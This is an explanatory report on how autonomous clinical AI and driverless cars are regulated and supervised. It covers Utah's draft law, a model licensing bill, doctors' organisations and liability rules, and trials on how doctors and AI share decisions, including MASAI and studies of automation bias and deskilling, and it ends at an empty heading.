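Software changes more often than most medical devices. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will test each one and what result would be acceptable, and assesses what could go wrong. It can then release a listed change without a new application if the change passes its test. If Doctronic's software came under such a plan, the company could not tune it to approve more renewals until the FDA had agreed to the change and its test.

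The FDA also oversees software that treats people. In 2016 it approved an insulin pump that uses a glucose sensor's readings to adjust the background dose every five minutes, without anyone approving each adjustment. But a doctor prescribes the pump, and the software controls only one drug using one measurement.

A prescription service is harder to classify. Federal law generally treats software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a device. A 2016 exemption covers software that advises a health professional who can check the reasons for the advice, but not a system that acts before any professional review. But states license the practice of medicine, and deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug is ordinarily a doctor's work. As a result, according to slides from the State of Utah, regulators have no category for software that behaves like a supervised practitioner and no standard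 way to report near misses. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors nationally, wants the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to its risk.

### Utah's draft law

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's duties include recommending changes in the law based on what it learns. On 24 November 2026 it posted a draft bill for the 2027 legislative session, which it wrote with Representative Dave Shallenberger. The office describes the text as "not set in stone".

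The draft sorts systems into three classes by what they may do before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides on it. A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before a provider has looked at the case. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

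Much therefore depends on the definition of meaningful review. A licensed provider must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Review doesn't qualify if the provider checks only a sample of outputs, checks them after they have reached the patient, confirms only that the software ran or that a form is complete, or lets outputs go ahead by default unless they step in. It also doesn't qualify if the provider is too overloaded, rushed or short of information to judge the output properly.

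These exclusions rule out most ways of saving a reviewer's time. Under the draft, holding a renewal for an hour so that a doctor can stop it does not count as review, though it may be a sensible precaution. The second and third stages of Doctronic's pilot would not qualify either, because they rely on later review.

Even in the pilot's first stage, some orders may not have been properly reviewed. A practitioner was still authorising every request in early November, as Tanner reported, but the reviewing doctors had sometimes wanted a laboratory result that was missing from the case. If the missing result mattered, a doctor who signed without it arguably had too little information for the order to count as reviewed.

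*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) gives a five-level scale that helps to place the pilot more exactly. In ascending order, the levels are informational support (A0), advice (A1), human-confirmed execution (A2), bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). Liu and Liu classify each pairing of a task and an action in its actual workflow, so one piece of software can sit at several levels.

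When Doctronic's software renews a prescription for a blood-pressure tablet, it prepares an order that is ready to send, which takes it past A1. In the first stage, a doctor must authorise the order before release, which makes it A2, provided the doctor knows enough for the authorisation to be "informed". In the second stage, the order goes out before any doctor has authorised it, so the software moves to A3 even though its task is the same. It stays at A3 in the third stage because the boundary depends on prior authorisation, not on how many orders doctors read later. It does not reach A4 because the drug list is fixed and the software can't change a dose.

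Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. They would require a safety case that links a system's authority to evidence from the place where it is used. Researchers still need to test whether different assessors would give the same system the same level.

Utah's draft would allow directive and autonomous systems to operate only under temporary agreements like the one Doctronic already has. A company might renew its agreement, but however good its evidence, it could not get more lasting approval unless the legislature changed the law again.

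Hospitals would take on paperwork for every AI tool, including the assistive ones. They would have to record:

- which version is running, and which of the three classes it belongs to
- which patients it is used on
- who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it
- who hears about failures, and who answers legal claims.

They could not make using a tool a condition of employment or payment, and the state could enforce all of these rules through the hospital's licence.

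Under the toughest provision, whoever controls a system that acts before review would count as a health-care provider and face malpractice claims as one. This includes the developer and anyone else who can, formally or in practice, launch the system, change its settings, limit what it does or switch it off. A patient could recover full compensation from any of them, and no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability.

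This would spare patients from proving whether the developer's software or the hospital's settings caused the harm. But it would also make whoever can switch a system off liable, so a hospital's lawyers might prefer to leave that power with the developer, even though somebody close to the patient ought to have it.

### The Cicero Institute's licence

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is mainly meant to create the permanent licence that Utah's draft lacks. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where state legislators debate and vote on model policies,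 also has a draft of the bill, titled *Clinical AI Services Act*.

The bill would license a company as a new kind of health-care provider. Software that only advises on non-urgent conditions would need no licence. A service that renews prescriptions for long-term illness would need a supervised rating if a clinician oversaw it and could intervene, and an autonomous rating if nobody had to supervise each case. Neither rating would allow it to prescribe controlled substances.

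New applicants would normally start with a two-year provisional licence, though the state official in charge could shorten this for a company that had clearly met the benchmarks. During that time the official could limit where the service operated, how many patients it saw and which medical conditions it handled. The official could also require doctors to confirm a set number of the service's decisions before relaxing the review requirement. A full licence would follow if the service performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in a similar specialty. The company would then report its performance every year, and the official could suspend the licence if safety declined.

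Courts use the idea of a reasonably prudent doctor to judge one person's conduct in one case. Officials would have to turn this standard into an error rate by measuring how often competent doctors make mistakes at the same task, which Utah's pilot did not do. They would also have to choose which doctors to compare the software with, since it could do better than a hurried covering doctor and still do worse than one who knows the patient.

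The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the proposal needed a full ethics review. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a licence, but only a provisional one, and only once its representative had sworn under penalty of perjury that it met the minimum requirements for safety, insurance and reporting. This licence would end when the state decided, or after 90 days at most. Until then, the company could treat patients on the basis of its own sworn statement. An understaffed regulator is the most likely to miss the deadline, and would also have the most trouble monitoring the companies it lets through.

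This authority would be hard to narrow once granted. A general rule that materially restricted AI providers would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. Practising clinicians would hold four seats and the public one, so their combined votes would be one too few. The governor could dismiss any member at any time, and medical boards could not restrict the use of a licensed service. The Cicero Institute presents these provisions as a defence against professions protecting their own income. Doctors do have an economic interest, but Azra Bihorac replies in Nonalgorithmic that the two-thirds rule, the damages cap and the insurance mandates plainly serve the interests of AI companies.

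The sandbox would also not fully contain the service. Its limits on location and patient numbers would not apply to consenting patients with a doctor's referral or attestation if they had several chronic illnesses, lived in an area short of clinicians, or couldn't get a timely appointment. The service might help these people most, but a trial on healthier patients would provide the least evidence about its safety for them.

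Auditors could struggle to reconstruct a bad decision. Companies would have to keep a record of every version of their software for two years, but not of inaccessible components from other firms, such as general-purpose language models. In a service built on one of those models, the model might have caused the mistake.

An injured patient could sue the company as a provider. The bill gives an example of suitable insurance: $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, adjusted for the number of patients. It adds a bond of at least $50,000. Three claims at the $1 million limit would exhaust the $3 million, and one faulty update could injure hundreds of people. During the sandbox period, the bill would cap damages for harms such as pain and suffering, unless the company had been grossly negligent, reckless or worse.

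If a company failed or lost its licence, it would have to transfer patients' records within 72 hours. The detailed requirements for this plan cover data, money and insurance, but they don't oblige anyone to find the patients another clinician.

The bill's legal basis is also uncertain. It treats autonomous clinical AI as a professional service, comparable to a test that a laboratory develops for its own use, rather than as a device. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas accepted a similar argument for laboratory tests and struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate them as devices. But trained staff carry out those tests, and federal statute already treats some clinical software as a device. Under the bill's own terms, it cannot authorise what federal law expressly prohibits, so a state licence would offer little protection if the FDA considered the AI a device.

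| Plan | Who grants authority | Proof | Duration | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device route | Federal agency | Trial results, or comparison with an existing device | No fixed end | Mostly left to state law |
| Utah's draft, for AI that acts before review | AI office and the agency that regulates the field | Set in each agreement | Temporary | Anyone who controls the system, for the full amount |
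| Cicero bill | State licensing official | Performance at least equal to a prudent human provider | Two years provisional, then a full licence | The company, with a cap on some damages in the sandbox |

Federal payment could matter as much as any licence. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Nonalgorithmic points out that Utah would keep this kind of system in its sandbox.

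### The doctors' organisations

The AMA holds that no AI system can hold a doctor's licence, according to the full headline of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* In June 2026 its delegates adopted a policy that AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing and care management must work within a physician-led team. The Texas Medical Association had pressed for that policy, according to its *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, and also opposes AI as an independent prescriber.

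A framework that the AMA published in October is more permissive. Its four questions concern which tasks an AI agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable, as Vaidya reported in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026). Under the framework, AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through performance. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic defines this as permission "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not to practise medicine. The AMA would therefore license a function of a system, whereas the Cicero bill would license the company as a provider.

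Bihorac objects to the company licence because a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask for an explanation. Hospitals and pharmacies already hold licences as organisations, so there is precedent for the idea, but licensed people make the clinical decisions inside a hospital. Under the Cicero bill, software could make those decisions. The only doctor an AI provider would have to appoint is a medical director, who would not be liable for the software's output merely by holding the post.

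State medical boards may set their own conditions. In December 2026 their national federation called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions (Landi 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The recommendations have no force until individual boards adopt them. Boards would have no power to apply them to licensed AI providers in a state that had passed the Cicero bill.

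### How liability changes a doctor's decision

The AMA wants to limit doctors' liability for AI errors, and argues that fear of lawsuits makes doctors hesitant to adopt AI. In a brief published on 29 October, it proposed dividing responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA has an obvious interest in this division, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors' fear of lawsuits is reasonable.

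Nonalgorithmic reports the results of a study in which Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University had 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. That rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it, but fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The exact numbers may not carry over to a courtroom, because each percentage comes from only part of the sample and real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate, but the rise of almost 17 points is still large enough to concern a radiologist.

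Given these results, a radiologist worried about lawsuits has a reason to keep the AI out of the department, because each flag creates a record that a patient's lawyer can use later. Once the AI is in place, the same radiologist has a reason to defer to it, because following a false alarm usually leads to further tests for the patient, while overruling a correct flag can lose a lawsuit. Doctors who respond to this pressure will order more unnecessary tests, and their review will be a weaker check on the AI.

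The false-alarm rate matters so much because people easily misread a flag. Even a good test can be wrong in about half the cases it flags. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test is about as accurate as the diabetic eye software. It will flag 87 of the 100 sick patients, but also about 90 of the 900 healthy ones. A juror who doesn't know this may take any flag as near-proof that the doctor was careless.

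A jury is more likely to hear that figure if the hospital has it. On 28 December 2026, a new federal rule will end the requirement that certified health-record systems disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain this information before they use a tool.

The draft would also change incentives directly. Neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself breach the standard of care. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Hospitals and developers would get no such protection.

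That presumption would make doctors less afraid of using AI, but it favours agreeing with the system, because it protects a doctor who follows a wrong output but not one who rejects a correct one. It may also reward doctors for knowing less, since a patient's lawyer could use the evidence and uncertainty a system displays against the doctor. Developers would still have reason to display warnings, because they could still face claims.

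A second experiment found that radiologists can use AI with less legal risk if they first read the scan themselves. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The first reading shows that the doctor exercised some independent judgement, but it takes up time that the AI might otherwise have saved.

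## Experiments on sharing decisions between people and AI

Utah's draft law, the doctors' organisations and the mock jurors all treat a doctor's judgement as protection against an AI's mistakes. Experiments can test that assumption by comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Researchers have run many such experiments in medicine, where a biopsy or a panel of experts can establish which answer was right.

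### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

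The software decided only whether a second radiologist would look at the scan. It could not clear a woman or call her back for more tests. The figures below combine the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the earlier counts of detection and workload collected in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

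| Outcome | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | – | 44.2% lower |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In the trial's protocol, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if the rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher with it. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that interval is just under the 20% limit, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

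AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Since random assignment should have made the two groups alike, most of the extra cancers were probably tumours that double reading would have caught at a later screening, or that would never have caused symptoms. Early detection may save a life if the tumour is dangerous, but treating a harmless one can only injure the patient. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, but MASAI measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

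Even so, MASAI is a good model for testing a partial transfer of authority in any field. It randomly assigned women to the new arrangement or the service's existing one, and compared the two under the same conditions. The researchers checked safety partway through, after 80,033 women, when the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Most usefully, they waited for mistakes that nobody had noticed to come to light. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed eventually shows up in the count of interval cancers, whereas Doctronic's agreement rates in Utah can't reveal mistakes that both sides missed.

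MASAI's result comes from one screening programme using version 1.7 of the Transpara software, and the trial can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the scans. When researchers applied a newer version to older Norwegian scans, it gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The same cut-off would therefore send a different set of women to two readers.

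Software can also behave differently in new clinics. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system in England's National Health Service. The system did well on 115,973 past mammograms. Researchers then ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed too much from the earlier ones.

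### Scans that no radiologist reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish trial in which software cleared low-risk scans with no human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with its help. All 31,301 women also had the standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same scans.

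The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But according to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, it also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, and failed the trial's test of being no worse than double reading on recall. About seven more women had to return for tests for every additional cancer found. Recall rose with ordinary mammograms but held steady with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

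The parallel reading protected the women because radiologists could still find a cancer in a scan that the software had cleared. For the same reason, the trial can't show what would happen to women if radiologists stopped reading those scans.

An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, also tested AI with no human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The remaining radiologist therefore added rather little to the number of cancers found.

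How a breast screening service divides work between radiologists and AI affects how much time it saves. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, compared several arrangements across published studies. Radiologists' workload consistently fell by half when AI sorted the scans, with no drop in the number of cancers found. Using AI as the second reader may only shift the work, because another person must settle each disagreement between the radiologist and the software.

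### Pairs that do worse than AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest survey of the older evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the pair did worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came in decision tasks, while pairs did better at creating content. Pairs tended to gain when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and to lose when the AI was more accurate.

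This is a demanding comparison, because a pair can beat an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone. But it is the right one for deciding whether to keep a reviewer, who has to fix more mistakes than they add. Suppose software gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer who catches 30% of its 50 mistakes fixes 15 cases. If the reviewer also wrongly overrules 2% of the 950 correct answers, they add 19 mistakes, so the pair makes four more mistakes than the software alone. If the software improves to 990 correct answers and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer fixes three mistakes and adds about 20.

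A hospital could still reasonably keep such a reviewer if the rescued mistakes were much more serious than the added ones.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate nearly all of today's systems, and their average is now mostly of historical interest, but later studies have found the same pattern. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

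A better way of combining doctors and AI narrowed the gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case separately from the doctor, list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% if they saw it at the start. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group of doctors who used it. GPT-4 alone had done about equally well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the way they organised the work.

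In both trials, the descriptions of the imaginary patients already included examination findings and answers to the right questions. Gathering that information is a large part of a doctor's job in a clinic, so neither trial shows that a hospital can do without the doctor.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Average scores are a poor guide to whether a reviewer will stop an AI system's worst mistakes, so some researchers have planted mistakes on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half recommendations that contained serious, deliberate errors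 in three of the six cases.

Doctors could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Across six cases, doctors offered sound advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those offered wrong advice in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the wrong advice lowered scores only in the three cases where it appeared, the gap in those cases averaged about 28 points.

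The training did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial can't show this because it included no untrained doctors. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than none. In a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below what they managed unaided, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

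Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Real screening software is wrong far less often, and no patient depended on these readings, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often they do in practice.

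AI can also mislead readers when it fails to mark a cancer. In a small study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This matters for an arrangement like MASAI's, where a scan with a low score gets only one reader, and the score may make that reader less alert. MASAI's count of interval cancers suggests that the arrangement worked overall despite this.

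When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, it harmed their accuracy about equally. A second human opinion can therefore also mislead the first doctor if that doctor sees it too early.

### Detection rates after AI arrives

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 they began routinely using software that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. As Sánchez reports, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

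A comment published alongside the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Scimex. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might explain the result. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software. Something else could have changed between autumn and winter, such as the mix of patients or the pressure on staff, and three months is a short time to measure either.

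Once the software had arrived, chance determined which patients got it, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. This makes it less likely that doctors lowered the detection rate in ordinary colonoscopies by using the software on the patients most likely to have adenomas. The analysis also adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found lower detection after exposure to AI.

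The cause of the drop is harder to establish than the drop itself. Experienced doctors may not lose a skill in three months, but they might look less carefully once they are used to software that highlights what they miss. If so, practice without the software might quickly restore their vigilance. There is also contrary evidence. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal" that doctors can learn from the software.

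Even if the drop is real, the software can still be worth using because it helps doctors find more adenomas while it is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, which the researchers put at a relative gain of 30%. The Polish drop was a relative loss of about 21%. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different hospitals, but a clinic with both effects would find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 41% of procedures.

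Doctors' loss of skill matters most when the software breaks down or the clinic withdraws it, and they have to work without it. Airlines have the same problem with pilots who rarely fly by hand. A clinic could check for this loss by regularly scheduling some procedures without the software and tracking what its doctors find.

### What makes review effective

Reviewers need time, but time alone doesn't protect them from automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, far longer than a covering doctor spends on a routine refill, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives as factors that worsen automation bias, but the investigators assumed this and did not test it.

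A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. People defer to an AI more when its answer is hard to check, and its explanations do not reliably help, because they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. AI has helped more in reading scans than in open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because its answers about scans are easier to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a paragraph about a likely disease takes nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis. The trials are consistent with this explanation, but none of them tested it.

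One follow-up trial did supply outside information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors with AI training who saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three AI models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two aids raised scores. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones, since models trained on similar text may share blind spots.

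Authority to refuse the AI's advice is harder to study in a laboratory, where refusing has no consequences for the doctor. In a hospital, it may lead to an argument with a manager or a lawsuit, and none of these trials varied that risk. But people also often reject advice they should follow. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject found people overriding algorithms even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and that highly trained experts did so most. Refusals are therefore worth recording and checking against what later happened to the patient. Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors override the AI and regularly testing their skill without it, but nobody has yet shown that either measure makes care safer.

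The advice to make a first judgement before seeing the AI's output has better support. In a Columbia University study, people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. One of the researchers says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that the effect was visible "even among physicians". However, in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did slightly better overall, and 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. That trial contained no planted errors and the AI was usually right, so deferring to it mostly helped.

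The doctors also influenced the AI. When doctors answered first, the AI could read their answers, and in 48% of a small sample of cases its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinic that relies on its doctors to catch rare mistakes should therefore hide each side's answer from the other until both have answered. Asking the doctor to answer first added between one and one and a half minutes to each case in that trial, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

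## Driverless cars

The doctors in those experiments had minutes to question an AI's answer, but someone supervising a car at 40 mph may have only a second or two. Engineers and regulators have therefore had to specify when a person is still expected to step in. Driverless cars also expose cyclists and other people on the road to a risk they never agreed to, whereas a patient chooses to use Doctronic.

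### Who has to respond

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels are easiest to tell apart by who must respond when something goes wrong. Up to Level 2, the driver must always respond, even if the car is steering and controlling its own speed. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver can stop watching the road, but must take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4, the car must handle its own failures, if necessary by stopping somewhere safe, so it needs no driver while it stays within its limits. A Level 5 car would have no such limits. None exists yet, and Level 3 cars are very rare, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

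The levels describe how much a car requires of its driver, not how well it drives. A Level 2 car may handle far more kinds of road than a Level 4 shuttle that circles a single campus, but only the shuttle's maker has promised that nobody needs to watch. Drivers of Level 2 cars are prone to automation bias because supervising is monotonous and many of them trust the system too much. At Level 3, a driver who has been reading a message may have to take over and make sense of the traffic within seconds.

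The operating limits of a self-driving system, which engineers call its operational design domain, usually cover roads, speed and weather. A Level 3 system might work only on motorways, below 40 mph, in dry daylight. If it starts to rain, the car prompts the driver to take over. A Level 4 taxi has no driver to take over, so it has to finish the trip safely or stop out of the way of traffic. The limits also affect how widely a good safety record applies. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and now runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, operates mostly in cities with little snow, so its record there provides almost no evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a blizzard.

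Remote staff make the levels harder to tell apart. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal while the car continues to drive, from a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving in real time. A car with a remote driver still has a human driver, who may be in another building or, under the state's rules, even another country.

### California's three permits

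California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives companies permission to drive on public roads in three steps. The state allowed testing with a safety driver under a 2012 law, and added permits for driverless testing and public deployment in 2018. By June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a safety driver, six had received one for driverless testing, and three had received one to deploy driverless vehicles, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change under the DMV's April 2026 regulations, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains.

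Until April 2026, a company in California could move to the next stage without completing a set distance. It had to name its operating limits, give the police a plan for dealing with its cars, and keep a communication link to each driverless car. For deployment, it also had to certify that its cars could obey the rules of the road. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds the required distances below.

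| Permit | Cars and light vans | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trained driver with a good record | Trained driver with a good record |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Public deployment | 50,000 more miles without a driver | 500,000 more miles without a driver |

These distances are too short to prove much. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only a rate above 60 crashes per million miles. American vehicles have about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a system could be many times worse than human drivers and still have a fair chance of finishing without a crash. Even 500,000 crash-free miles would rule out only a rate above six per million. The mileage requirement can reveal gross faults, but assurance of safety depends mostly on another new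 requirement, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are acceptably safe. Like Doctronic's agreement in Utah, the permits specify how much experience a company needs more clearly than how well its system must perform.

The DMV has also changed what companies report. Companies used to report disengagements, the times when the automation shut off or a test driver took control. That figure was easy to misread, since a company could lower it by driving on easier streets. Companies will now report their mileage, system failures and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. They must also report hard braking, but only for vehicles under a testing permit.

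### Traffic violations and heavy trucks

Police in California could not easily ticket a car with no driver. An officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The notice carries no set fine, and the state Assembly could not say what the DMV would do with it. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the system relies on companies to forward complaints against themselves. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that what happens after a notice matters more than the missing fine, since a few hundred dollars means little to a big company.

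The DMV's new power to impose partial restrictions could give the notices some force. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now cut a company's fleet, area or hours, ban its cars from driving in certain weather, or require it to put safety drivers back in them. The company can ask for the restriction to end once it has data showing it has fixed the problem. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

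The same rules allow driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds, which California had previously banned. At least 100,000 of the miles in each testing phase must be driven in the state. The trucks must keep to routes that are legal for their size and weight, and generally avoid streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route between depots or similar sites. They can't carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household goods for people who are moving. A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of cars.

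### The miles needed to judge deaths

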